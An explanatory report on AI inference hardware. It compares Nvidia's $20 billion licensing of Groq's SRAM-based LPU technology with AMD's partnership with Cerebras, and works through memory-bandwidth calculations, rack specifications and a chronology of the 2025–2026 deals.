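# Buying or partnering for fast AI inference: Nvidia's Groq deal and AMD's Cerebras partnership

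## Why on-chip memory speeds up AI answers, and how Nvidia and AMD each obtained it

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Most inference happens on graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia is the largest seller of GPUs, and AMD is its main rival. A GPU can serve many users at once, but it generates each answer at a moderate pace. To generate answers faster, two younger American companies, Groq and Cerebras, designed chips that keep the model in static random-access memory (SRAM), a very fast memory on the processor itself. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license Groq's technology, and in July 2026 AMD announced a partnership with Cerebras.

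TechRadar's *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode*, published on 29 July 2026, presented the two deals as rival ways to get fast token generation. It said AMD had gained access without spending the $20 billion that Nvidia paid for a non-exclusive licence. It also noted that AMD and Cerebras had disclosed no financial terms, and that their main performance figure, up to five times more output per watt, was measured against a Cerebras-only system, not Nvidia's racks. TechRadar described that figure as the result of internal testing, but a footnote in AMD's announcement attributed it to modelling (AMD, 2026). Nvidia has since signed a partnership with Cerebras too, so the contrast between the two companies' approaches is less clear than it was in July.

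### How a model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a stack of layers. To produce one token, a processor has to run the text through every layer in order. In each layer, attention relates the current token to all the earlier ones, and then a feed-forward network (FFN) processes the current token alone. In large models, the FFNs contain most of the weights.

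The work has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the processor takes in the whole prompt, along with any files and earlier conversation. All of that text already exists, so the processor can work on thousands of tokens in parallel. It stores intermediate results for every token at every layer in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", two sets of numbers used in attention), so it doesn't have to process the same text again for each new word.

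In the next stage, decode, the processor writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The arithmetic units can hold only a small part of the model at once. By the time they finish the last layer, they no longer hold the weights of the first, which they need to start the next token. Each new token therefore requires reading all the weights from memory again, along with the KV cache, which grows as the answer gets longer. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, compared reaching memory outside the chip to going down the street for the mail.

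This matters a good deal for software agents, though hardly at all for a person reading a chat reply. Agents write long stretches of reasoning and code and may take hundreds of turns over one task. Nvidia gives the example of an agent that has to write 5,000 tokens. At 100 tokens per second, that takes 50 seconds, and popular agent tools run closer to 60. At the speeds SRAM chips now reach, it takes about a second and a half.

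### Why memory sets the pace

Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters for every token, with 70 billion parameters at one byte each. Every token requires 70 GB of reading. Nvidia's current GPU rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs and a total memory bandwidth of 1.6 petabytes per second according to Nvidia, or about 22 terabytes per second for each GPU. The most that one of those GPUs can deliver to one user is therefore:

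22,000 GB per second ÷ 70 GB per token ≈ 314 tokens per second

Faster arithmetic would not raise that number. A token takes roughly 140 billion operations (one multiplication and one addition per parameter), which the GPU could finish in about 3 microseconds at its peak rate, but reading the weights takes about 3,200 microseconds. With a single user, the chip's computing units therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time.

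Prefill is instead limited by computing power, so faster memory would barely help. When the same GPU processes a 10,000-token prompt, it reads the weights once for all the tokens. That still takes 3,200 microseconds, but the arithmetic now takes at least 28,000.

GPU operators cope with the decode problem by batching. If a hundred people are waiting, the GPU can read the weights once and write one token for each of them, which raises the theoretical total to 31,400 tokens per second. But batching doesn't improve interactivity, the speed each user sees, which is still at most 314 tokens per second. The attention part of decode also gains little from bigger batches because each user has a separate KV cache, as the blogger jianyuh points out in *Nvidia Inference*. Long conversations also slow decoding. If the cache takes 160 kilobytes per token, a plausible size for a model of this kind, a conversation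 of 100,000 tokens adds 16 GB to every read and lowers the ceiling from 314 to about 256 tokens per second.

SRAM provides more bandwidth than high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the usual memory for AI GPUs, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Every processor has some SRAM, mostly as a small scratchpad, but Groq made it the main store for the model's weights, as The Decoder explains. When Nvidia presented its first Groq-based product, Ian Buck, who runs its data-centre computing business, said that GPUs offer more memory but the Groq chip's memory is much faster (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Nvidia's published specifications for that product, the Groq 3 LPX rack, show how large both differences are. The per-GPU figures below are the rack totals divided by 72.

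| | Vera Rubin NVL72 (HBM) | Groq 3 LPX (SRAM) |
|---|---|---|
| Processors per rack | 72 | 256 |
| Memory per processor | about 288 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Bandwidth per processor | about 22 TB/s | 150 TB/s |
| Memory per rack | 20.7 TB | 128 GB |
| Bandwidth per rack | 1.6 PB/s | 40 PB/s |
| Ceiling for one user, 70 GB model, whole rack | about 23,000 tokens/s | about 570,000 tokens/s |

Both numbers in the last row are calculated, and real systems are unlikely to reach them. The best public measurement of an LPX rack comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which ran Gemma 4, a dense model with 31 billion parameters, on a system in one of Nvidia's data centres. With 100,000 tokens of context, the median speed was 3,431 tokens per second. That is extremely fast by industry standards, but less than 1% of what the bandwidth would permit. The rack could in theory read all of Gemma in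 under two microseconds, which leaves most of the 291 microseconds it took per token unexplained.

In a second test, with a tenth of the context, Artificial Analysis measured practically the same speed, 3,382 tokens per second. This helps rule out memory as the cause, because if memory reads were still limiting speed, the much longer KV cache in the first test should have slowed the system down.

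Nvidia says coordination between chips limits the Groq rack's speed. Each chip can hold only a tiny part of the model, so at every layer the rack has to split calculations across many chips and combine the results. Every transfer between chips starts with a fixed delay while the system picks a link, synchronises the two ends and resolves any conflict with other traffic. In a big batch, this delay is negligible compared with the time it takes to move the data. For one user at top speed, each transfer is tiny, and the delay can cancel out the time saved by splitting the work. The same problem keeps the GPU rack far below its own ceiling of 23,000. Groq addresses it by having the compiler, the software that prepares the model for the chips, schedule every transfer in advance. Cerebras makes one processor out of an entire silicon wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM, so that far more of the traffic stays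 on the chip.

Any chip designer can put more SRAM on a chip. It is harder to make hundreds of small memories, or a dozen very large chips, work as one machine. That takes a network, a compiler and people who know how both work, which helps explain what the $20 billion was for.

Dotson reports Amazon's figures for its Ergo model, which writes 400 tokens per second on the company's Trainium3 chip alone and peaks at 2,200 with an SRAM chip alongside. Using the peak makes the improvement look larger, but a gain of around five times on one model is probably a better guide to the speedup users will notice than any ratio of bandwidths.

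### The price is capacity

An SRAM cell needs several transistors to store one bit, and it takes up space on the most expensive silicon in the machine. This is why each Groq chip has only half a gigabyte of it. That limit is tolerable for a model the size of Gemma, but it becomes a problem for the larger models that companies want for serious agent work.

A model with a trillion parameters at half a byte each takes up 500 GB. Kimi 2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about this size, and AMD and Cerebras used it for their efficiency figure. Its weights would fill four LPX racks, or about a thousand Groq chips. On Cerebras's hardware they would fill twelve wafers. Two Rubin GPUs could hold the same weights in HBM with some room to spare, and TechRadar reckons that a single rack of Helios, AMD's new GPU system, could hold them about sixty times over. None of this counts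 the KV caches, which need space as well, and more of it with every user. (An LPX rack does have another 12 TB of ordinary DDR5 memory, but that memory is off the chip and far slower.)

A mixture-of-experts model needs less memory bandwidth, where HBM is weak, than a conventional model of the same size, but just as much capacity, where SRAM is weak. Kimi, for example, has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so only 32 billion of its trillion parameters are active at a time. Amazon's Ergo is similar, with 55 billion active out of 1.1 trillion, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). For Kimi, this cuts the data read per token from 500 GB to about 16 GB, but all 500 GB must stay within reach because the next token may need different experts. On the two GPUs that can hold Kimi,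 the bandwidth ceiling for a single user is already around 2,800 tokens per second.

According to The Decoder, the investor Gavin Baker argued after the Groq deal that SRAM has the advantage in decode because fast access matters more there than total capacity. That seems right for one user and a model that fits in the SRAM. For a trillion-parameter model, limited capacity raises the cost, because the operator has to buy a thousand chips and keep them busy. Running prefill on the same chips uses them poorly, because prefill needs computing power and benefits little from fast memory.

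### Splitting the work between two machines

The obvious remedy is disaggregated inference, which gives each machine the work it does well. A GPU rack with plenty of HBM does the prefill and sends the KV cache to an SRAM machine, which does the decode. The idea predates both deals. In September 2025, some months before it paid for a chip suited to decode, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill alone. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025) argued then that disaggregation could reach its full potential only with hardware specialised for each phase.

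AMD and Cerebras divide the work this way, with Helios processing the prompt and the wafer generating the answer. Amazon and the new Nvidia-Cerebras system do the same with their own pairs of machines. One advantage is that the two machines exchange little data, because the KV cache is transferred only once per turn and the SRAM machine then works alone. The drawback is that the SRAM machine must hold all the weights as well as the cache.

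Nvidia also describes a finer division for its own racks, the attention-FFN split, in which the two machines share the decode itself. The GPUs keep the KV cache in their larger HBM and compute attention over it, while the LPX rack runs the feed-forward layers from SRAM. The SRAM has no space for the cache, which grows with every user and every turn. The split requires the machines to exchange intermediate results once per full-attention layer for every token. A model with 20 such layers generating 1,000 tokens per second for one user needs 20,000 exchanges per second, and a delay in any of them delays the answer.

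In a third arrangement, a small draft model on the LPX rack predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model on the GPUs checks them all at once. This needs much less SRAM, because only the small model has to fit, and the speedup depends on how many of the predictions are correct.

### Buying, partnering and building

A company that sells GPUs or its own AI chips but has no fast decode machine can get one in three ways. It can buy the technology, as Nvidia did with Groq. It can partner with another company, as AMD did with Cerebras, so that each keeps its own chip and the two combine them in one service. Or it can build the chip in-house, as Amazon did with an SRAM chip from its own design group.

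Nvidia agreed to spend about $20 billion in cash to license Groq's technology, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's $20B Groq Deal Spotlights SRAM Shift* (2025). It also hired much of Groq's staff but did not buy its shares. In this kind of licence-and-hire deal, which critics call a reverse acquihire, the startup continues to exist as a separate firm. The Decoder called the deal a "quasi-acquisition", and jianyuh wrote that Nvidia had "functionally acquired" Groq. Those descriptions are fair for most engineering purposes, but the legal difference affects what Nvidia can keep from others and how regulators may treat the deal.

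AMD's partnership with Cerebras gives it a customer and a place in a fast system, but not a decode chip of its own to sell. TechRadar wrote of AMD gaining access to SRAM decode. Under the plan AMD announced, however, Cerebras will install Helios racks in its own data centres and offer the joint service first through its own cloud.

TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* anticipated the choice, listing five options for Nvidia's rivals after the Groq deal, including living with the bottleneck, partnering with Cerebras, and moving some of the computing into the memory chips. It also described those rivals, including AMD and Amazon, as facing the same physics problem "without access to the solution". That now seems too strong, because Nvidia's licence was non-exclusive, Cerebras was open to partners, and Amazon had its own chip to show within a year of the deal.

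### Chronology

- Late December 2025: Nvidia agrees to license Groq's technology for about $20 billion, as TrendForce reports on 30 December.
- 16 March 2026: Nvidia presents the Groq 3 LPX rack, according to SiliconANGLE.
- May 2026: Cerebras lists on Nasdaq at $185 a share and closes its first day at $311.07, by TechRadar's figures.
- 23 July 2026: AMD and Cerebras announce their partnership and promise a first service in the second half of the year.
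- 29 July 2026: TechRadar sets AMD's partnership against Nvidia's $20 billion.
- 24 August 2026: Nvidia announces that LPX is in full production and names Nebius as the first AI cloud to adopt it.
- 1 December 2026: Nvidia and Cerebras announce a multiyear collaboration that pairs Nvidia GPUs for prefill with Cerebras systems for decode.
- 1 December 2026: Cerebras shares jump about 26% on the news, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026).
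- 1 December 2026: Amazon opens a limited preview of Trainium3SR, which adds an SRAM chip to its Trainium3, as Dotson reports.

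## The case for buying: Nvidia and Groq

Jonathan Ross, a former Google engineer who helped invent Google's AI chip, founded Groq in 2016, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX: Everything we know*. Groq spent years developing a processor it called the language processing unit (LPU) and ran a cloud service, GroqCloud, on its own chips. Under the deal, the chip's designers went to Nvidia, which licensed the technology, while GroqCloud stayed with Groq.

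### What Nvidia got

On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Ross, Sunny Madra (Groq's president) and other members of the team would join Nvidia to "advance and scale the licensed technology". Groq would remain an independent company under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and GroqCloud would continue without interruption.

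Nvidia got the right to use Groq's chip design and hired many of the people who knew how to develop it further. It did not buy any shares in Groq, customer contracts or existing products. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that Nvidia would build the design into future products. By early January, Groq's founder, Ross, was using the title of chief software architect, according to W.Media's *Nvidia licenses Groq's tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026). The title suits the founder of a company that makes LPUs, because an LPU depends on its software far more than a GPU does.

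### The Groq 3 LPX

The Groq 3 LPX rack, Nvidia's first product from the deal, holds 256 LPUs in 32 trays of eight. Each chip links directly to the other seven in its tray. More links run through the back of the rack to the other trays, and ports at the front connect to the racks on either side.

The LPX rack has plenty of memory bandwidth but fairly little computing power. Nvidia lists it at 315 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second), against 3,600 for the Vera Rubin NVL72 GPU rack. The real gap is smaller, because the GPU figure is for 4-bit numbers and the LPX figure is for 8-bit ones, but it is still large enough to make the LPX a poor choice for prefill.

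Groq's compiler handles scheduling and data placement that a GPU handles in hardware. While a GPU is running, its circuits select which data to keep in nearby memory and which operation to run next. Their choices are usually good, but the time they take varies. Groq removed these circuits and has the compiler assign every piece of data a physical location and every operation a clock cycle before the model runs. Data then crosses the chip at one step per cycle. StorageReview cites Groq's chief architect, Igor Arsovski, who explains that the compiler can determine where a piece of data will be ten cycles from now because it will be exactly ten steps away.

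The compiler plans the traffic between chips in the same way. Data travels in 320-byte packets, which carry no address because the compiler has already set what each chip will receive and when. A chip can send the first part of a result while still calculating the rest. Each chip has its own clock, and clocks drift, so the hardware keeps correcting for the difference.

The analyst Jon Peddie writes in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* that this design trades flexible execution for a schedule that treats chips and workload as one system. He says Nvidia still has to prove several things at scale, including the range of models the design can run.

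No useful model fits on one chip, so the compiler also has to divide the model across many. It can assign a few layers to each group of chips, so that each token passes from group to group. This adds capacity but does little to speed up responses for a single user, because only one group works on that user's token at any moment. Alternatively, the compiler can split each layer across many chips that work at the same time, which is called tensor parallelism. This does speed up responses for a single user, as long as the chips can combine their results quickly, and the planned traffic between chips helps most with combining them.

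Much of this predates the deal. Groq's previous system put 264 chips in four racks, using the same eight-chip groups and the same kind of scheduled links. StorageReview concludes that the networking technology "has not changed; it has been scaled", with links almost four times as fast and about four times as many chips per rack. Nvidia mostly contributed the system around the chips: a liquid-cooled rack in its standard format, a connection to its GPUs, and software to run the two together. ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* similarly argues that Nvidia licensed the technology to build rack-scale systems, not to put a single LPU into a server.

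### Three uses beside Vera Rubin

Nvidia describes three ways to combine an LPX with a Vera Rubin rack. They differ mainly in how much the SRAM has to hold and how often the two racks exchange data.

| Arrangement | Work done by the LPX | What its SRAM must hold | What passes between the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill-decode split | All of decode | All the weights and every user's KV cache | The KV cache, once per turn |
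| Attention-FFN split | The feed-forward layers of decode | The feed-forward weights | Intermediate results, at every full-attention layer of every token |
| Drafting | A small model that guesses ahead | The small model and its own cache | Guessed tokens and corrections |

The prefill-decode split is the simplest of these, and it works well for a model that leaves enough SRAM free for the caches. Long conversations quickly use up that space. With the earlier figure of 16 GB for a 100,000-token conversation on a 70-billion-parameter model, eight users' caches would fill an LPX rack and leave no room for the model.

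The attention-FFN split avoids this by leaving the caches on the GPUs. It works as a loop:

1. The GPUs process the prompt and keep the resulting KV cache in their HBM.
2. To write a new token, the GPUs compute attention for one layer, which means comparing the current token with the earlier ones in the cache. The result is a list of a few thousand numbers.
3. The GPUs send that list to the LPX, which runs it through the layer's feed-forward network. In a mixture-of-experts model, it runs only the experts chosen for this token.
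4. The LPX sends its result back, and the GPUs begin attention for the next layer.
5. After the last layer the GPUs have what they need to pick the token, and the loop starts again for the next one.

Dynamo, Nvidia's software for distributing inference work across machines, manages these exchanges. It also determines which requests need the fast path, so bulk jobs such as overnight document processing can stay on the GPUs.

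Why give the LPX the feed-forward layers and not attention? StorageReview works through the example of DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model. Each of its experts consists of three tables of numbers, each measuring 7,168 by 2,048, and most layers have 256 experts to choose from:

3 × 7,168 × 2,048 ≈ 44 million parameters per expert

44 million × 256 ≈ 11.3 billion parameters per layer

The feed-forward networks contain about 669 billion parameters across all layers, or nearly 98% of the model. These weights stay the same size as a conversation grows. Only the KV cache gets bigger, so the GPUs take on the extra work while the LPX does the same amount of work per token.

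Even with the split, a large model still needs a lot of SRAM. Moving attention to the GPUs takes only about 2% of DeepSeek R1's weights out of SRAM. At one byte per parameter, the remaining 669 GB would still fill slightly more than five LPX racks. The split does save the space that caches would take up, so the operator can predict how many racks a model needs without knowing how long the conversations will be.

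The 70-billion-parameter example also gives a rough idea of the possible speedup. With 100,000 tokens of context, the ceiling for a single Rubin GPU was about 256 tokens per second. Suppose that 10 GB of the model's weights belong to attention. If an LPX takes over the other 60 GB, the GPU has only those 10 GB and the 16 GB cache left to read:

22,000 GB per second ÷ 26 GB per token ≈ 846 tokens per second

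The LPX could in theory read its 60 GB in 1.5 microseconds, which is negligible here. Most of the remaining time goes to reading the cache, and the operator can shorten that by spreading attention over more GPUs. The real gain would be smaller, because the two machines can't work on the same token at the same time. A feed-forward layer can't start until attention has finished.

Drafting works because checking the small model's guesses takes little time. As in prefill, the GPUs read the weights once for several tokens. The large model keeps the guesses before the first wrong one and supplies the correct next token itself. If the small model proposes four tokens and each has an 80% chance of being right, a pass yields about 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. Wrong guesses waste some time but don't make the answer worse. StorageReview expects a small draft model to fit in one or a few trays,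 so drafting is probably the cheapest way to start using LPUs with a very large model.

### Nvidia's argument for owning both machines

Nvidia calls its approach "extreme codesign". In its August announcement, Nvidia wrote that breakthrough performance comes "not from optimizing individual components in isolation, but from codesigning every layer". In the same announcement, it contrasted the LPX with standalone accelerators, saying that the LPX's GPUs and LPUs "jointly compute every layer of an AI model".

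The attention-FFN split is the best argument for this view because the two machines exchange data at every layer, so a slow connection slows down every token. If they exchanged data only once per turn, a slow connection would delay the start of an answer by a fraction of a second. Nvidia argues that this kind of work needs a network "designed with the silicon, compiler, and serving stack". A company that makes all of these can change whichever one is causing the delay, while two companies would first have to agree on what to change and show each other much of their plans.

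Nvidia also criticises designs that put a lot of computing and memory on one chip, arguing that they only postpone the networking problem until a model outgrows the chip. It names no company, but the description fits Cerebras's wafer. The criticism is partly fair, since a trillion-parameter model needs about a dozen wafers. But it also applies to the LPX, because the same model needs four LPX racks, and the links between racks are much sparser than those inside one.

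The evidence for codesign is still thin, especially for large models. Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin with LPX will deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its previous-generation GB200 NVL72 rack, at 400 tokens per second per user. Because that comparison also includes the change in GPUs, Nvidia's revenue estimates are a better guide to what the LPX itself adds. Compared with the GB200 rack, Nvidia expects up to five times the revenue per megawatt from Vera Rubin alone and up to ten times with the LPX. The LPX would therefore roughly double revenue per megawatt, which would be a very good result for an add-on. The Artificial Analysis test used Gemma 4, which is small enough to fit in a single LPX rack, so a fast result there is little evidence of how well GPUs and LPUs share the layers of a much larger model.

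Software is another part of the case. At its GTC conference in March, Nvidia said that the LPU works as an accelerator within CUDA, the platform developers use to program its GPUs, and that the system passes work to the LPU automatically. daily.dev's *Nvidia slaps Groq into new LPX racks for faster AI response*, a summary of an article in The Register, notes that CUDA support for LPUs is not yet native. These claims are compatible, because a GPU program can pass work to an LPU even if nobody can yet write CUDA code for the LPU itself. The lack of native support probably matters little to a company that only wants to run a standard model, but a company with an unusual model might have to wait for Nvidia's engineers.

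Buying everything from one supplier also makes a data centre easier to plan. The LPX uses the same rack format as the rest of the Vera Rubin range, which Nvidia describes as a "single universal rack". If demand for very fast answers is lower than expected, the customer's GPU racks can still train models and run ordinary inference. In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, Kerravala (2026) argues that Nvidia's advantage has always come from the systems, software and supply chain around its chips rather than the chips themselves. If so, Groq's design is worth more inside Nvidia than it was at Groq, which had a fast chip but much less built around it.

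Finally, with the LPU designers on its staff, Nvidia can plan future LPUs to fit its own GPUs, which Kerravala reports are mapped out through Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a generation called Feynman in 2028. An outside partner would have its own schedule and other customers to please. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq's LPX to Break Into Inference* compares the role planned for Groq's chips with that of Mellanox, the networking company Nvidia bought in 2020, whose technology now connects Nvidia's racks. The comparison is useful for the engineering, but Nvidia bought Mellanox outright, with its products, its customers and exclusive control of its technology.

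Nvidia has since weakened its own argument by deciding to use Dynamo in its new partnership with Cerebras as well, so the software advantage is not limited to machines Nvidia designs. Nvidia evidently thinks a system built with a partner can be good enough to sell.

### From the deal to the first customers

Nvidia presented the LPX less than twelve weeks after the deal and announced full production eight months to the day after it. A new chip normally takes years to go from design to volume production, so Groq had almost certainly done most of the work on this one before the deal. Although Nvidia bought no existing products, it seems to have gained a nearly finished one. For a company worried about losing the market for fast inference, that head start may have been as valuable as the technology.

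The LPX replaced Rubin CPX, Nvidia's earlier prefill chip. StorageReview infers from the March presentation that the CPX rack "evolved into" the LPX rack, while according to daily.dev's summary, Nvidia effectively abandoned the earlier idea. "Evolved" understates the switch from prefill to decode. StorageReview had doubted from the start that CPX offered much beyond what a Rubin GPU could do. Nvidia seems to have reached a similar view within about six months of announcing the chip, and decided that decode was the stage that needed a special chip.

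Nebius, the first AI cloud to adopt the LPX, plans to offer it through Token Factory, its service for running models. Nebius's chief technology officer, Danila Shtan, said the company wanted every step of an agent's work to feel instantaneous, according to CBINEWS's *英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速* (2026). Two better-known companies in the same Nvidia announcement were adopting other products. CoreWeave was using Nvidia's networking equipment, and SpaceXAI had chosen Nvidia's Vera CPUs.

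Groq itself is another early customer. In August it said it would install LPX and Vera Rubin racks in its own cloud, with Dell as its hardware partner. It had become an official Nvidia cloud partner the same month.

It is unclear whether any customer is running LPX racks yet. Full production means only that Nvidia is making them in volume. Artificial Analysis ran its test on Nvidia's own system. Peddie described Nebius's deployment as a plan, and Groq's August statement referred to its LPX capacity coming online in the future. In October, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) still described Groq's deployment as planned. Nvidia announced on 17 November that Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped, so customers are at least receiving the GPU racks that the LPX is meant to accompany.

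### Can others use the same technology?

The obvious objection to paying so much for a non-exclusive licence is that Groq can license the same technology to another company, and could also keep developing its own chips and compete with Nvidia directly. Converge Digest's *Nvidia Taps Groq Inference IP to Scale Global AI Workloads* interprets the agreement as leaving both companies free to pursue parallel platforms and customers.

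A competitor could formally license Groq's technology, but the chip design is of little use without its compiler, and the competitor would need people who could adapt that compiler to each new model and hardware generation. Groq's founder and some of his engineers now do that work at Nvidia. Nvidia's valuation of the deal supports this view, since Nvidia put the existing technology at $2.5 billion and attributed most of the rest to the workforce and future development.

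Groq's history since then supports this reply. Groq says that more than six million developers and companies have built on GroqCloud, and that it is the only team that has operated LPUs in production at scale. That experience is valuable, but it is in running the chips, not designing them. For its next generation of hardware, Groq is buying racks from Nvidia that Nvidia built on Groq's own technology. Groq would have had little reason to do this if it still had a strong design team and a chip close to completion.

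According to Downing, some of Groq's former engineers are suing its board, alleging that the deal gave Nvidia both the LPU and the team that built it, and that the board kept billions from other shareholders. The engineers have a financial interest in showing that the licence was a sale of the company, so their description is not neutral. But they worked on the technology, and their description matches what Groq has done since.

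The reply weakens over time. Engineers change jobs, and a rival with an experienced compiler team could make better use of a licence than a newcomer. The rival would still have to catch up with a product already in production, and any improvements Ross's team makes at Nvidia would presumably belong to Nvidia.

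## The case for partnering: AMD and Cerebras

Cerebras was already running a fast decode machine for paying customers when AMD needed one, so AMD could get access without buying a chip design or hiring a team to develop one. The two companies announced a "technical partnership" on 23 July 2026 at AMD's Advancing AI event.

### What the companies announced

Under the plan, Helios racks in Cerebras's data centres will process the prompts, and Cerebras's Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE) will generate the answers. The companies expect to offer the service first through Cerebras Cloud in the second half of 2026.

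Some press accounts mixed up the two companies' roles. Tom's Hardware opened its report by crediting AMD's processors with low latency and Cerebras's with high throughput, which is backwards, although it later described the division of work correctly. 권 (2026), in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*, wrote that AMD would integrate Cerebras's chips into its own systems within the year, but AMD announced no such plan, and its racks go to Cerebras.

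AMD and Cerebras didn't disclose the price, number of racks or duration of their deal. eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips* (2026) points out that they also didn't specify the supported models or the network that will connect the two machines. They didn't say whether either company could make similar deals with others, but Cerebras, at least, has since shown that it can. It is working on a similar service with Amazon, which uses Amazon's Trainium chips for prefill, and it signed its agreement with Nvidia on 1 December.

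### A processor the size of a wafer

Chipmakers print their designs on discs of silicon 30 centimetres across, called wafers. They normally print many copies of a chip on each wafer, cut them apart and throw away the faulty ones. Their customers then mount the good chips on circuit boards and wire them together. Cerebras instead makes a single processor from each wafer. Its WSE-3 is a square about 21.5 centimetres on each side, with more than 50 times the area of the largest chip that standard methods allow.

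Cerebras keeps the wafer whole to avoid the delay between chips, which also limits the speed of Nvidia's LPX rack. Data moving between separate chips has to pass through sending circuits, a cable or circuit board, and receiving circuits. On a wafer, it moves along very short wires from one core (a small processing unit) to the next, taking about one clock cycle per core.

Manufacturing defects were long the main argument against chips this large. A few dozen defects are normal on that much silicon, and a company that sells the whole wafer can't throw the bad parts away. Cerebras divides the wafer into about 900,000 identical cores, each about a twentieth of a square millimetre, so a defect wastes very little silicon. It adds some spare cores and routes data around any that don't work. Chip-printing machines can expose only a small area at a time, leaving gaps where the wafer would normally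 be cut, so Cerebras and its manufacturer, TSMC, run extra wires across those gaps. The finished wafer draws more than 20 kilowatts, which is one reason Cerebras sells it inside a complete liquid-cooled system, the CS-3, and not on its own.

The wafer's 44 GB of SRAM is spread evenly over the cores, so each core has about 48 KB next to its arithmetic circuits. A single core reads its memory at about 23 GB per second, which is slower than the memory in a laptop. But all 900,000 cores can read at once, for a total of 21 petabytes per second.

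The table compares one wafer with Nvidia's LPX rack and a Helios rack, using Helios specifications from AMD (2026). The last row is capacity divided by bandwidth.

| | One Cerebras wafer | Groq 3 LPX rack | Helios rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | SRAM | SRAM | HBM |
| Capacity | 44 GB | 128 GB | 31 TB |
| Bandwidth | 21 PB/s | 40 PB/s | 1.7 PB/s |
| Time to read all of it once | about 2 microseconds | about 3 microseconds | about 18,000 microseconds |

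Julie Choi, Cerebras's chief marketing officer, said the wafer has 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026). The ratio is about 950 for a current Rubin GPU, so Choi may have had an older GPU in mind. Because the wafer is so much larger than a GPU, it is fairer to compare it with whole racks. The wafer has about 13 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack and roughly half that of an LPX rack.

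### Models that need several wafers

Most of the models that companies want for agents don't fit in one wafer's 44 GB of memory, so Cerebras splits them across several wafers. Each wafer holds a few consecutive layers, and the last one produces the token. Groq's compiler can split a model across groups of chips in the same way.

Kimi, the trillion-parameter model in AMD and Cerebras's efficiency estimate, has 61 layers. Its weights need twelve wafers, so each wafer would hold about five layers. For every token, the system has to make about twelve transfers between wafers, each of 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes. At 2,000 tokens per second, each token takes 500 microseconds. If a transfer took 5 microseconds, all twelve would take up 60 of those, a noticeable but tolerable delay. Nvidia's attention-FFN split exchanges data far more often, so it depends much more on a fast connection.

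Only one wafer at a time works on a given user's token, as with Groq's groups of chips, so the operator needs roughly a dozen simultaneous users to keep every wafer in the line busy.

Those users also need space for their KV caches. Twelve wafers hold 528 GB, which leaves 28 GB after Kimi's weights. Kimi compresses its cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, so a 100,000-token conversation takes 7 GB, and only four would fit. An operator serving long agent sessions would therefore have to add wafers just for the caches. Four more wafers would raise the limit to 29 conversations.

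### What Cerebras gets from Helios

Without a partner, Cerebras has to run prefill on its wafers too, which leaves them less time to generate answers. The companies estimate that their combined system can produce up to five times as much output per watt as a wafers-only system. If that is even roughly right, prefill has been an inefficient use of Cerebras's hardware.

Helios has the computing power for this job. One rack combines 72 of AMD's Instinct MI455X GPUs with 18 EPYC CPUs, and its peak is 1.4 exaflops (1.4 billion billion operations per second) with 8-bit numbers. A 10,000-token prompt for Kimi takes at least 640 trillion operations:

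2 operations × 32 billion active parameters × 10,000 tokens = 640 trillion

At its peak, a Helios rack could do that in about half a millisecond. Real systems fall well short of their peaks, but even at a quarter of that speed, the rack would process about 500 such prompts per second. So one Helios rack could probably serve many wafers, unless most prompts are very long.

Helios also has about 700 times as much memory as a wafer. That memory could store the caches of agents that are waiting for a tool to finish, so that the GPUs don't have to process the same conversation again, although the companies haven't said they will use it this way. The extra memory doesn't help much with the shortage of space during decode, because the wafers still have to hold the caches of the conversations they are answering.

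### Why AMD might prefer a partner

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, argued that inference's "growing diversity requires a more flexible approach". A company that processes documents overnight wants as many tokens as possible for its money, while a programmer waiting for a coding agent wants the answer quickly. Choi, who described the combination of the two machines as "one plus one equals five X", said demand for fast inference is strongest in agentic coding, real-time voice and multimodal generation (producing images or sound as well as text).

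This is a good argument for using two kinds of machine, but Nvidia makes much the same argument for selling both kinds itself. The case for a partnership therefore depends on what AMD gains by leaving the second kind to another company.

The most obvious benefit of partnering was that it saved AMD time. AMD would have needed years to design something comparable to Cerebras's wafer-sized processor, but the partnership let it promise a service within months. Cerebras had already worked out how to make, cool and program the processor, and it had customers using it. Its filings list OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business among the most important. In July, Nvidia's LPX was still a month away from full production.

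AMD can also keep its own engineers on GPUs, where they have plenty to do. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) sets out a new generation of Instinct GPUs for 2027 and another for 2028, each with its own version of Helios. At the July event, Su said that no single chip suits every job, but that GPUs would keep most of the AI chip market because they can adapt to new models, as 권 reports.

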